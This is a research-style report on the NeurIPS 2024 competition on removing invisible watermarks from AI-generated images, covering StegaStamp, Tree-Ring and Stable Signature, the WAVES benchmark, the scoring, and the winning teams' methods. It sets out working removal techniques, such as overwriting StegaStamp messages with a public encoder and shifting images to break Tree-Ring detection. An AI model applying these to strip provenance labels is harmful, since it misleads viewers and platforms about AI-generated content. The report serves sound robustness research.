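# Erasing the Invisible: the NeurIPS 2024 competition on removing image watermarks

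## How invisible image watermarks work and what the WAVES benchmark found

Erasing the Invisible was a competition at NeurIPS 2024, a large annual machine-learning conference, in which teams tried to remove invisible watermarks from AI-generated images without visibly damaging the images. The top five teams in its two tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average, according to *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025). The competition drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The organizers say on its website (Erasing the Invisible, 2024) that it was inspired by *WAVES* (An, Ding, Rabbani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing methods) that ranked three leading watermarks by how well they withstood attack.

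### Embedding, detection and false alarms

An invisible watermark is a signal embedded in an image so that people cannot see it but a matching detector can read it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical watermarking system into two stages. First, the owner of an image generator embeds the signal. Later, the detector program extracts whatever signal is there and compares it with a reference or a secret key to decide whether the image carries a given watermark. Some watermarks carry a message, such as a number for the model or the user, while others only indicate that they are present.

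An attacker can try to remove a watermark by changing the image so that the detector no longer flags it. The competition was about this kind of attack. An attacker can also try to forge a watermark by making the detector find one in an image that its owner never marked. Cao and colleagues classify resistance to removal as robustness and resistance to forgery as security, and a watermark can be good at one and bad at the other.

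A detector rarely recovers the signal perfectly, because ordinary compression and resizing damage it, so the owner has to choose how close a match to require. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses a 48-bit message. An unmarked photograph yields 48 roughly random bits, of which about 24 match by chance. If the detector flags only images with at least 41 matching bits, it wrongly flags fewer than one unmarked image in a million. A lower threshold would catch more marked images that have been damaged, but it would also flag more unmarked ones.

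False alarms matter because platforms check so many clean images. Fernandez and colleagues describe a detector that works without any watermark, catches half of all generated images and wrongly flags one clean image in 100. A platform that receives a billion images a day would wrongly flag 10 million of them. An and colleagues therefore score watermarks by the share of watermarked images still flagged when the detector wrongly flags one clean image in 1,000, which is called TPR at 0.1% FPR (true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate). That is strict for a research benchmark, but the billion-image platform would still have about a million false alarms a day.

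Many papers instead report AUC, a score that averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, with 1 as perfect and 0.5 as guessing. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many marked images at a low false positive rate. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) tested DwtDct, an older frequency-based watermark, on unattacked images. Its AUC was 0.974, but only 62% of marked images were detected at a 1% false positive rate.

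### StegaStamp: a message added to a finished image

Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) designed *StegaStamp* to work like an invisible QR code, so that a phone camera could read a link hidden in a printed photograph. That aim explains much of how the method behaved in later tests.

An encoder network takes a finished image and a 100-bit message and produces a residual, a faint pattern the same size as the image. Adding the residual to the image gives the marked version. A second network, the decoder, estimates the 100 bits from the marked image. Training adjusts both networks together, penalizing wrong bits and visible differences from the original image.

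Tancik and colleagues inserted simulated damage between the two networks. Each training image went through random changes of perspective, blur, colour shifts, noise and JPEG compression before it reached the decoder, so the networks could reduce the penalty for wrong bits only by using patterns that survive this damage. On photographs of printed images, a version trained without the damage recovered 49% of the bits, no better than guessing, while the full version recovered 99%. Over 1,890 photographs of prints and screens, the full version recovered 98.7% on average. The drawback is that the residual is sometimes visible in large smooth areas of a picture.

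### Diffusion models, VAEs and regeneration

Tree-Ring and Stable Signature both build the mark into the generator, so they need some account of what the generator does. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. During training, real images receive noise according to the formula

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ shrinks as the step number t grows, so that later steps are noisier. A network is trained to estimate the noise in xₜ. To generate an image, the program begins with pure noise and uses those estimates to work back towards a clean picture.

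Running diffusion on every pixel takes a lot of computation, much of it wasted. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe details nobody can perceive. They added a compression network around the diffusion model. This network is closely related to the variational autoencoder (VAE), and the watermarking literature calls it a VAE. Its encoder shrinks an image to a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. With a shrinking factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Diffusion runs on the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end.

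Generative models can also redraw an existing image so that it looks almost unchanged, a process called regeneration. The model compresses the image, usually adds some noise and removes it again, and decodes the result. The encoder discards imperceptible detail, where many watermarks are hidden, and the decoder makes up new detail in its place.

### Tree-Ring: a pattern in the starting noise

Wen and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, put the watermark in the noise from which generation starts instead of adding a residual to the finished image. They take the Fourier transform of that noise, which expresses it as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and write a key into a small disc at the centre, where the lowest frequencies are. In the main version, the key is a set of concentric rings, each with a single value. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle,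 which leaves the rings unchanged. The ring values come from the same bell curve as ordinary noise, so the model can process the altered noise normally. Generation then runs as usual, and the watermark results in small differences in layout that a viewer cannot tell from chance.

Detection runs generation backwards. The method depends on a sampling procedure, DDIM, that involves no randomness after the starting noise, which makes the process approximately reversible. The detector encodes the image into a latent, steps back towards an estimate of the original noise, takes the Fourier transform and measures the average distance from the key inside the disc:

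d = (1/|M|) · Σ |kᵢ − F(x′)ᵢ|

Here M is the disc, k is the key, and F(x′) is the transform of the recovered noise. The detector flags the image when d is small enough. The noise recovered from an unmarked image should be close to normally distributed, and Wen and colleagues also use this to derive the probability that a match arose by chance.

The method depends on the accuracy of the backward run, as its designers acknowledged. *Invisible Watermarks* (2024), a later reproduction, shows how fragile that accuracy can be. It gives nearly the original results for untouched images, but its AUC under rotation was 0.463, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.935 in the original paper. Changing the model version and the sampling procedure did not fix this. The result is awkward for the design because rotation is the distortion that the rings should handle best.

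### Stable Signature: a mark trained into the decoder

The early open-source release of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, added its watermark after generating the image, and anyone with the code could turn the watermark off by disabling one line. To make a watermark that was harder for users to remove from the program, Fernandez and colleagues built it into the weights of the VAE decoder.

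The Stable Signature first trained an encoder and an extractor to hide and read messages, much as StegaStamp does, and then discarded the encoder. It next fine-tuned the VAE decoder until the extractor could read one fixed 48-bit signature in every picture the decoder produced, with a second penalty to keep the pictures close to those of the original decoder. The fine-tuning took fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor, and it left the diffusion part of the model unchanged. At a false positive rate of one in a billion, detection caught 99% of unmodified images and 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area.

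The paper also found that passing marked images through unrelated autoencoders weakened the signature only when it heavily distorted the images. The generator's own autoencoder, with its original unmarked decoder, erased the signature and left a good picture. Fernandez and colleagues considered access to this autoencoder a demanding assumption, since a company need not release its original model. An and colleagues were less reassured, because companies often take their autoencoder from a public source, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3.

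### The WAVES tests

Each of these methods was first tested in a different way, so the results could not be compared. StegaStamp was tested against five attacks and scored by the share of correct bits, Tree-Ring against six attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and Stable Signature against twelve attacks, also scored by the share of correct bits. An and colleagues ran the same 26 attacks against all three methods. They chose these methods because earlier studies had already broken the main alternatives with simple attacks.

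The attacks fall into three classes. Distortions are edits such as rotation, cropping, blur and JPEG compression, alone or combined. Regeneration attacks use a VAE or a diffusion model to recreate the image, sometimes over several rounds. Adversarial attacks make small, calculated changes to the pixels that disrupt how a neural network processes the image. The attackers had no access to the real detector, so they computed these changes against a public image encoder or a surrogate detector they had trained.

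The benchmark uses three sets of 5,000 clean images for comparison, each with text prompts: Stable Diffusion outputs from DiffusionDB, photographs from MS-COCO, and DALL·E 3 images. At a 0.1% false positive rate, a detector can wrongly flag five of 5,000 clean images as watermarked, so testing a much stricter threshold would have needed far more data.

Evaluating an attack requires measuring image quality as well as detection, since painting an image grey defeats any watermark. An and colleagues used eight quality measures in four groups: pixel-level similarity, statistical distance between sets of images, perceptual similarity, and scores for aesthetics and visible artifacts. They rescaled each measure so that the 10th percentile over all attacked images became 0.1 and the 90th became 0.9, then averaged the results within each group and across the groups. A lower value of the resulting quality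 degradation score, Q, means less damage to the image. Q is relative to the attacks tested, so a Q of 0.3 places an attack among the gentler ones but does not show whether a person would notice the change.

WAVES ran each attack at several strengths and plotted detection against Q, which gives a curve for each attack. The dangerous attacks reduce detection while keeping Q low. The contest later judged its entries on both detection and Q.

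### Why the three marks fared so differently

The table gives average TPR at 0.1% FPR over all attack strengths and all three image sets. The last column is the range of average Q across the three watermarks.

| Attack | StegaStamp | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diffusion regeneration | 0.943 | 0.612 | 0.001 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Four rounds of diffusion regeneration | 0.909 | 0.443 | 0.000 | 0.44–0.48 |
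| Public autoencoders of the generator's type, no diffusion | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.217 | 0.21–0.24 |
| Adversarial, against the generator's own VAE encoder | 1.000 | 0.448 | 0.998 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Adversarial, against a surrogate trained on two users' marked images | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.999 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Rotation | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.594 | 0.62–0.65 |

Stable Signature was almost undetectable after one regeneration because its watermark comes from one particular decoder, and regeneration uses a different decoder that wasn't trained to add it. The autoencoder row supports this explanation. Even without diffusion, new decoders lowered Stable Signature's average detection to 0.217 but hardly affected Tree-Ring.

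Tree-Ring's mark is in the broad structure of the latent, most of which survives regeneration. Regeneration does harm the backward run, because the detector has to recover the starting noise from an image that this noise did not quite produce. An and colleagues found the backward run inaccurate even on unattacked images. Tree-Ring's average of 0.612 in WAVES is consistent with a mark that is damaged but not erased. *PP-Mark* (2026), however, reports Tree-Ring detection at 0.93 to 0.95 after regeneration, and Stable Signature at 0.02 to 0.04. Its heaviest setting was 100 noise steps, while the WAVES average includes settings up to 200, which may account for part of the gap in Tree-Ring's scores. The collapse of Stable Signature looks solid, but Tree-Ring's exact score depends on the set-up.

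StegaStamp kept 0.943, which An and colleagues attribute to the simulated damage in its training. Blur, noise and compression all destroy fine detail, so a message that survives them probably sits in coarser and stronger patterns, which a regenerating model tends to reproduce along with the rest of the picture. Those patterns are also easier to see. *WARP* (2026), a newer benchmark with 34 attacks and a false positive rate of 0.01%, still ranks StegaStamp as the most robust of the watermarks added to finished images, though it reduces visible quality markedly more. *WARP* also ranks regeneration with FLUX, a more recent image generator, among the most destructive attacks, but some watermarks built into generation, such as Gaussian Shading, withstand it better.

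Adversarial attacks reverse the ranking of the two generator-based marks, hurting Tree-Ring more than Stable Signature. Tree-Ring's detector begins by encoding the image with a VAE, so a tiny change to the image that disturbs the latent also disrupts every later step. The extractors for StegaStamp and Stable Signature were trained separately from the generator, and attacks computed on surrogate models did not transfer to them. An and colleagues also tried to forge Tree-Ring's mark using a surrogate detector, but failed. Forgery requires the exact pattern, while scrambling the latent is enough to remove a mark.

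Rotation made all three watermarks harder to detect, StegaStamp most of all. StegaStamp was trained on modest shifts of perspective, but the benchmark rotated images by up to 45 degrees. Rotation also degraded the images about twice as much as a single regeneration did, as measured by Q.

### Advice, and what the attackers did not know

An and colleagues advise developers to avoid publicly available VAEs. Their data support this advice for Tree-Ring. The adversarial attack cut detection to 0.448 when it used the generator's own encoder, but detection stayed at 0.888 or higher when it used a different one. The benefit is less certain for Stable Signature, because an unrelated compression autoencoder still cut average detection to 0.516.

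They also recommend training watermarks to withstand more kinds of damage, including regeneration and adversarial changes. In internal tests, adding blur and rotation to the training of Stable Signature's extractor made it more resistant to both but slightly reduced image quality. Redundant bits could help rebuild a damaged message. Since the three watermarks fail under different attacks, an owner might put more than one into the same image.

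Every number in the table is limited by what the attackers knew. In all 26 attacks, they did not know which watermarking algorithm they were facing, and the best-informed knew only the generator's VAE encoder. An and colleagues chose this as the realistic case and said that knowing the algorithm could make adversarial attacks more effective. The benchmark left largely untested adaptive attacks, which are designed for one watermark using what is known or inferred about it. Ding and colleagues gave the contest two tracks that differed in how much the attackers knew about the watermarks.

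## Organizers, tracks and scoring of the competition

Furong Huang's research group at the University of Maryland led the competition. The Erasing the Invisible website lists 19 organizers, 12 of them at Maryland and the rest at Yale, Johns Hopkins, UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and UC San Diego. Several of the organizers had built the WAVES benchmark. In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025), the winning team thanks Huang and Tom Goldstein for organizing the contest, and Mucong Ding, Tahseen Rabbani, Bang An and Chenghao Deng for their support throughout it.

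The organizers had experience with both designing and removing watermarks. Goldstein and Yuxin Wen had helped design Tree-Ring, a variant of which was one of the contest's targets. *WAVES* credits two studies co-written by other organizers with showing that regeneration removes some watermarks. Xuandong Zhao, Lei Li and Yu-Xiang Wang worked on one, and Mehrdad Saberi and Soheil Feizi worked on the other.

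### Timetable

Registration and a warm-up phase opened on July 31, 2024. The organizers postponed the start of submissions twice, then accepted them from September 16 to November 7. Submissions closed two days later than planned because of a problem with Codabench, the online platform that hosted the contest. The organizers announced the winners at a three-hour NeurIPS workshop on December 15, where the winning teams gave short talks.

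The organizers supplied a practice kit for the warm-up. Its models, watermarks and images differed from those in the contest, but its metrics were the basis for the final evaluation, according to Erasing the Invisible's *Competition 101*. Teams could therefore estimate on their own computers how much an attack damaged an image, but they could not check whether it had worked because only the organizers had the real detectors.

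### What attackers knew in each track

In the black-box track, teams received only watermarked images. The organizers meant this to represent a company that keeps its watermarking method secret to make removal harder.

In the beige-box track, each image came with a label naming its watermarking method. Shamshad and colleagues report that half of the images carried a modified StegaStamp and half a variant of Tree-Ring. The teams knew generally how each algorithm worked, but they did not have its settings or the model that generated the images. Knowing the method allowed adaptive attacks, which WAVES had largely left out. For instance, a team could study how the public version of StegaStamp changes an image, although the contest's version differed.

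Even in the black-box track, teams got some information from the detectors, because a public leaderboard showed how each entry had scored. A team could submit up to five times a day, enough to test about 265 versions of an attack in one track over the 53-day submission phase. Shamshad and colleagues used leaderboard results to compare diffusion models and found that one removed watermarks better than the others. An attacker outside the contest would get this feedback only if the watermark's owner offered a public detector or a platform's response revealed whether it had found the mark.

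### From 50,000 planned images to 300

The contest used far fewer images than the organizers first announced. On the NeurIPS website, *Erasing the Invisible*, by Ding, Rabbani and colleagues, described 10,000 images for developing attacks and a final test on 50,000. Shamshad and colleagues report 300 images per track.

The announcement probably describes an early plan. It also gives the contest dates as July 18 to October 31, but the organizers did not keep to them, and NeurIPS (2024) warned that any information about its competitions could change. The published results are consistent with a final test of 300 images. Shamshad and colleagues list the top three places in each track, and all six detection scores match a whole number of images out of 300. For example, the winning black-box score of 0.043 corresponds to 13 images. Six such matches would be unlikely if the final test had used 50,000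 images.

With only 300 images, small differences in rank mean little. In the black-box track, the detector still flagged 13 of the winner's images and 19 of the runner-up's, but a different set of 300 images could easily have changed that gap.

The small number of images also let teams work by hand. The winners looked at every black-box image and sorted the images into groups before choosing how to treat each group, which would hardly have been practical with 50,000. The contest was therefore a better test of what a determined team can do to a few hundred images over several weeks than of whether one automatic attack would work on a large and varied set.

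### Rules, prizes and participation

Anyone could enter, in teams of any size, and a team could compete in both tracks. Teams could discuss the contest in general terms but not share code or submissions. The organizers banned the use of loopholes, such as a leak of the underlying model.

During the contest, the organizers doubled the prize pool to $6,000 in September and raised it to $7,000 in October. The black-box track offered $5,100 in total, with $3,200, $1,200 and $700 for the first three places. The beige-box track offered $1,900, with $1,200 and $700 for the first two. Employees of the University System of Maryland could not win prizes.

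Leading teams had to give the organizers their methods and code for checking. Human judges then selected the winners, as a safeguard against entries that exploited weaknesses in the quality measures. Some of these measures can be built directly into an attack, and Suri's *My submission to the ETI Challenge* describes an entry that did this with five of the eight. The top three teams in each track are in the same order as their computed scores, so the judges do not seem to have rearranged them.

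Ding and colleagues count 298 teams, which made about nine submissions each on average, so most evidently stayed far below the daily limit. In *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*, Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2025) report that their team placed fifth out of only 65 participants. Their attack was on 150 StegaStamp images, half of the beige-box set, so the 65 are probably the entrants in that track alone. The two figures may also differ in who was counted, for example if the larger one includes teams that never reached the final leaderboard.

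### The detection score, A

Each entry received a detection score, A, and the quality degradation score, Q. Serzhenko and colleagues give the formula that combined them:

score = √(A² + Q²)

A lower score is better. On a graph with axes A and Q, the score is the straight-line distance from the point where the detector flags nothing and the images are undamaged. All six results that Shamshad and colleagues reproduce match this formula to within rounding.

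A is the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate, so an A of 0.10 means that the detector still flagged 30 of the 300 attacked images. For each watermarking method, the organizers ran the detector on 10,000 unwatermarked images and measured how far each decoded message was from the real one. They set the threshold at the distance that only ten of those images (0.1%) fell below by chance. The detector flagged an attacked image if its decoded message was closer to the real one than this threshold.

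An attack therefore only had to damage the message until the match was no better than the closest matches among clean images, even if traces of the watermark remained.

### The quality score, Q

Q combines the eight quality measures from WAVES. The table shows the weight that Serzhenko and colleagues report for each measure, along with the winning team's result on the StegaStamp images. The last column is the result multiplied by the weight.

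| Measure | What it compares | Weight | Winner's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Pixel values, in decibels | −0.00222 | 28.061 | −0.062 |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Local brightness, contrast and structure | −0.113 | 0.823 | −0.093 |
| NMI (normalized mutual information) | How well one image's pixel values predict the other's | −0.0988 | 0.326 | −0.032 |
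| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Statistics of two whole sets of images | 0.00153 | 30.786 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-FID | The same, using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 0.00507 | 2.831 | 0.014 |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual similarity) | Features that a neural network extracts from each image | 0.341 | 0.078 | 0.027 |
| Change in aesthetics | Predicted attractiveness before and after | 0.0450 | not given | |
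| Change in artifacts | Predicted visible flaws before and after | −0.144 | not given | |

The measures need rescaling because PSNR is often between 20 and 40, while SSIM rarely leaves the range from 0 to 1. A plain average would mostly reflect whichever measure has the largest numbers. FID rises as image quality gets worse, but PSNR falls, so measures like PSNR have negative weights to ensure that more damage always raises Q.

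The printed weights cannot be the whole formula. The six known products add up to −0.099, and the same sum for the winner's Tree-Ring images is −0.033, but the team's leaderboard Q for the track is 0.153. A negative Q would also make no sense in this score, because squaring it would penalize unusually good quality.

What is missing is almost certainly a constant. WAVES rescales each measure m by a straight line,

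n(m) = 0.1 + 0.8 · (m − a) / (b − a)

where a and b are the measure's values at the 10th and 90th percentiles of damage. Multiplied out, this is a weight times m plus a fixed number. An average of eight such lines therefore has the form

Q = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₈m₈ + c

Serzhenko and colleagues give the eight weights but leave out the constant c. Suri lists the same values for five of them, so the weights are probably right. The constant doesn't matter when comparing the Q of two attacks, but it affects the final score because the formula squares Q.

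The measures do not count equally because they are averaged group by group. LPIPS is the only measure in its group, so it makes up a quarter of Q, while PSNR, SSIM and NMI share a quarter. An attack can therefore move pixels out of place with a fairly small effect on Q, provided that the picture stays similar to the original by neural-network measures.

### What the score rewarded

Suppose a team's attack leaves 30 of 300 images flagged, with a Q of 0.15. The table compares two ways to improve it.

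| Entry | Images still flagged | A | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.180 |
| Half as many images flagged | 15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.158 |
| Less damage to the images | 30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.156 |

Cutting Q by a fifth helps slightly more than halving the number of flagged images. The formula squares both Q and A, so a team gains most by reducing whichever is larger. At the start that is A, the detection term, because an entry that leaves every watermark intact has an A close to 1 and scores very poorly even if its images look good.

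Near the top of the leaderboard, Q was the larger number, so quality mattered more. For example, an entry with 12 images still flagged and a Q of 0.14 would improve its score from 0.146 to 0.140 by removing the last 12 watermarks. It could get the same improvement by lowering Q to 0.134, a reduction of about 4%. The winners made this kind of trade in the beige-box track. Their final version left about 11 images flagged, up from about seven in their first version, but it damaged the images less and had the better score.

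Suri argues that a practical attacker would care far more about image quality than about the detection rate, since someone whose upload is blocked can try again. On this view, the contest's emphasis on quality among the leading entries was realistic. But the argument depends on the attacker finding out when an attempt has failed. Someone who gets only one try, or who never learns whether it worked, has more reason to accept visible damage for a better chance of removing the mark.

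## The leading entries and why the watermarks failed

Shamshad and colleagues, a team from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in the United Arab Emirates, won both tracks. They report the final leaderboards, where lower is better in every score column.

| Track | Place | Team | Detection (A) | Images still flagged, of 300 | Quality (Q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
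| Black-box | 1 | MBZUAI | 0.043 | 13 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Black-box | 2 | Sharif | 0.063 | 19 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| Black-box | 3 | UFL | 0.087 | 26 | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| Beige-box | 1 | MBZUAI | 0.037 | 11 | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Beige-box | 2 | Sony | 0.050 | 15 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Beige-box | 3 | Sharif | 0.127 | 38 | 0.222 | 0.256 |

Third place in the black-box track is in doubt. *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* (2025), an article from TRAILS, an AI institute at the University of Maryland, lists Sony instead of UFL. The winners' poster, *Winning Solution to the NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* by Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, supports UFL and lists the two teams under different names.

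A single student at Sharif University of Technology in Iran made the Sharif entry in the beige-box track, according to TRAILS. The poster lists the black-box runner-up under the same team name, so that student probably finished in the top three of both tracks.

MBZUAI and Sharif both had better totals in the black-box track, where they knew less about the watermarks. The two tracks used different watermarks, so the extra knowledge in the beige-box track may still have helped. The beige-box images carried only StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, two of the stronger methods available. TRAILS reports that the contest had eight watermarking pipelines in all, from older, basic methods to advanced ones, so the black-box set probably included some easier targets.

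### How secure first place was

Shamshad and colleagues say they beat the runners-up on detection by 31.7% in the black-box track and 26% in the beige-box track. Those percentages come from differences of six and four images, respectively.

If the 300 images are a random sample of the images an attack might face, the standard error of the gap between two detection scores is

SE = √( A₁(1 − A₁)/300 + A₂(1 − A₂)/300 )

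For the top two black-box teams, the standard error of the gap is 0.018, nearly as large as the gap of 0.020. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.016 to 0.056, so the runner-up's attack could do better on a new set of images. In the beige-box track, the standard error of 0.017 is larger than the gap of 0.013.

The formula assumes that the two teams' failures were independent, but both teams attacked the same 300 images. If they tended to fail on the same ones, the winner's lead would be more reliable than the formula suggests.

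MBZUAI's overall win is much safer than its lead in removal because the team also damaged the images less. In the black-box track, where its Q was 0.136, it could have left 30 images flagged instead of 13 and still beaten the runner-up's total. Its margin in the beige-box track was similar.

### StegaStamp: what a public copy gave away

StegaStamp had withstood regeneration best in WAVES, but the contest teams, unlike the WAVES attackers, knew which images carried it and could download a publicly available working copy.

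The MBZUAI team used a public copy to watermark each picture twice, with opposite messages. The two versions differed only in the watermark, so a VAE trained on these pairs could learn which details carried the message and how to change them without disturbing the rest. Shamshad and colleagues report that the training took less than two hours on one GPU.

An ordinary VAE has no such guidance, and StegaStamp's message is strong enough to survive being passed through one. That strength may have helped the adapted VAE, since a strong, regular pattern should be easier to learn than a faint one.

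The attack worked even though the contest used a modified StegaStamp, so small changes to a published watermark gave little protection, at least in this case.

The fifth-place team, Serzhenko and colleagues, attacked the same weakness more directly by using the public copy to read the message in each image and write its opposite on top. StegaStamp needs no secret key to write a message, so anyone with a compatible encoder can overwrite the owner's. The team reports that this removed all 150 StegaStamp marks, with a Q of 0.130.

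Those numbers give a score of 0.130 under the contest's formula, where lower is better. That score isn't directly comparable with MBZUAI's winning 0.157, which also covers the 150 Tree-Ring images, for which Serzhenko and colleagues give no results. Their team finished fifth, so its total must have been at least 0.256, the third-place score, and its Tree-Ring results were probably much worse.

The winners and the fifth-place team can be compared roughly on StegaStamp alone. The winners' six reported quality measures imply that their Q was about 0.07 lower on StegaStamp images than on Tree-Ring images. If the two halves average out to the track's 0.153, the winners' Q on StegaStamp was about 0.12. That is close to the fifth-place team's 0.130, so the two attacks seem to have damaged image quality by similar amounts. Shamshad and colleagues do not say how many of their 11 surviving watermarks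 were StegaStamp's, so the attacks' removal rates on StegaStamp cannot be compared.

Reversing a message may also leave evidence. An image without the watermark would match about half the bits by chance, so an image that matches almost none is as suspicious as one that matches nearly all. A detector that flagged both might catch some images with reversed messages, depending on how completely the attack reversed the bits.

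### The cost of repairing the images

The adapted VAE removed the watermarks but dulled the pictures' colours and contrast. The MBZUAI team added two repair steps. The first adjusted each picture to look more like the watermarked original, and the second restored the original's colour and contrast. Shamshad and colleagues scored the beige-box entry at each stage.

| Version | Images still flagged | A | Q | Total |
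|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted VAE | 7 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| With image-by-image adjustment | 10 | 0.033 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
| With colour and contrast restored as well | 11 | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 |

The repairs cut Q by a fifth, and most of that gain came from the first step. Without the repairs, the team would have finished second, behind Sony's 0.183, even though the unrepaired version removed more watermarks than any other version in the table.

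The attackers' only reference was the watermarked image, so each repair pulled the picture back towards it. Shamshad and colleagues say that restoring the colour and contrast did not bring the watermark back, and that step added only one flagged image. Over both steps, the number of flagged images rose from seven to 11, as one would expect if some of the signal had returned, although a difference of four could also be chance.

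### Tree-Ring: a key that depends on position

The MBZUAI team removed Tree-Ring watermarks without any training or a generative model. They shifted each image slightly sideways and patched the narrow strip at the edge where the shift was visible.

To see why this worked, recall that Tree-Ring's key is a set of values in the Fourier transform of the starting noise. Each value is a complex number that records the strength of a wave and its phase, meaning where its peaks fall. Shifting a pattern sideways by s positions changes those values as follows:

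F′(u) = F(u) · e^(−2πi·u·s/N)

Here N is the width of the pattern and u is the number of times the wave repeats across it. The exponential has a size of 1, so every wave keeps its strength, but its phase changes, and the change is larger for waves that repeat more often. (The formula is exact if whatever leaves one side reappears on the other, and approximate for an ordinary picture.)

When the picture is shifted sideways, the noise that the detector recovers moves roughly with it. The rings stay in place and keep the right strengths, but their phases are now wrong. Since the detector compares complete complex values with the key, the measured distance grows and the match fails. The ring shape is meant to withstand rotation and does not protect the phases from a shift.

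The VAE may have made detection even harder, because a small shift of the image changes which pixels the VAE compresses into the same latent cell. That could add error to the backward run.

Later work suggests that dependence on position is a common weakness. MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* (2026) describes RAVEN, an attack from MBZUAI and Michigan State University that redraws a scene as if from a slightly different viewpoint. According to the article, designers mostly test watermarks against changes to the same picture, such as compression, noise or colour shifts, but the detectors still rely on a pattern tied to particular positions. RAVEN cut average detection to about 2% for watermarks built into the generation process. Because it also redraws the image with a diffusion model, this result does not isolate the effect of changing the viewpoint.

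The contest's scoring penalized the sideways shift more heavily than a viewer probably would. Shamshad and colleagues report much lower PSNR and SSIM for the shifted images even though their content remained very similar.

### Visible traces in the black-box track

In the black-box track, the MBZUAI team found traces of the watermarks in about two-thirds of the images. Some were visible near the image borders, and others appeared as circles or squares in the image's Fourier transform. The table shows the resulting groups and how the team treated each one.

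| Trace | Images | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 102 | Strong regeneration with a diffusion model |
| Border patterns | 49 | The approach used against StegaStamp |
| Circles in the Fourier transform | 49 | The approach used against StegaStamp |
| Squares in the Fourier transform | 100 | Gentle regeneration and a small sideways shift |

The organizers may have used 50 images for each of six watermarks. The contest had eight pipelines, and if two were in the beige-box track and the other six in the black-box track, the 300 images would divide evenly among those six. Each group's size is within two images of a multiple of 50. If the set was divided this way, the first and last groups each combined two watermarks, and the team misplaced very few images.

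Keeping a watermarking method secret gives limited protection if its output has a recognizable pattern. The team only needed to recognize that certain images belonged together and find a treatment that worked on them, without identifying the exact algorithm.

Shamshad and colleagues had to redraw the images without visible traces more heavily, and this group lost the most perceptual quality of the four, including some fine detail. They avoided strong regeneration elsewhere because, in their tests, PSNR dropped abruptly from 26 to 22 decibels past a certain strength. They do not give detection results by group, so it is unclear whether the 13 surviving watermarks were concentrated among the images without traces.

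### Attacks that did not work

The MBZUAI team also tried several more general attacks, some of which left too much of the watermark. In one, a diffusion model redrew images from their outlines and a written description. The new pictures looked coherent, but most of the watermarks survived. Shamshad and colleagues suggest that the outlines kept each new image so close to the original that the watermark signal was preserved.

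Adversarial attacks modelled on those in WAVES did not meaningfully disrupt the watermarks either. This matches the WAVES results for StegaStamp but not for Tree-Ring. The team does not say which watermarks it tested the attacks on, so its finding may not conflict with the Tree-Ring result.

Other attacks removed or weakened the watermarks but badly damaged the images. Four rounds of regeneration removed most traces of the watermarks but washed out the textures. The team also had an untrained neural network reconstruct each image, expecting it to reproduce natural structure more readily than a hidden signal. This weakened most watermarks but smoothed away texture and shifted the colours. Several simpler edits, including changing colours and masking selected frequencies, damaged the images and still left part of the watermark intact.

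Shamshad and colleagues illustrate most of these failures with sample images and no contest scores, so the evidence is weaker than for the winning attacks. A team with more time might have made some of the failed methods work. Still, the failures fit the organizers' account of the contest, in which TRAILS reports that the winners all tailored their attacks. In the beige-box track they matched an attack to each known watermark, and in the black-box track they grouped the images and tuned their methods to the groups.

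### Results beyond the winning team

Teams other than MBZUAI also succeeded in removing watermarks. Ding and colleagues give a removal rate of at least 89% for the top five teams, but this is an average rather than a minimum for each team, since the third-place beige-box entry removed about 87%. According to TRAILS, the organizers concluded that most of the eight pipelines were not robust enough against the leading attacks.

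"Most" leaves room for an exception, but neither the abstract of the technical report nor TRAILS names the black-box watermarks or gives a removal rate for each. A high average could hide one watermark that held up well while the others failed. It is also unclear whether the newer methods did better than the old ones, or whether the combinations that TRAILS mentions were harder to remove than single watermarks.

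Ding and colleagues say they have released the images, evaluation tools and results, which should let other researchers study these questions. The US National Science Foundation's repository is due to make its copy of their full report public on June 9, 2027.

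## What the results mean for labelling AI-generated images

Companies now use invisible watermarks to label AI-generated images, and EU law requires some kind of machine-readable mark. These labels should at least survive ordinary editing, such as cropping, compression and screenshots. They may also have to survive casual attempts to remove them with free tools. The contest tested the hardest requirement, which is to survive a skilled attacker who studies the watermark and adapts the attack to it.

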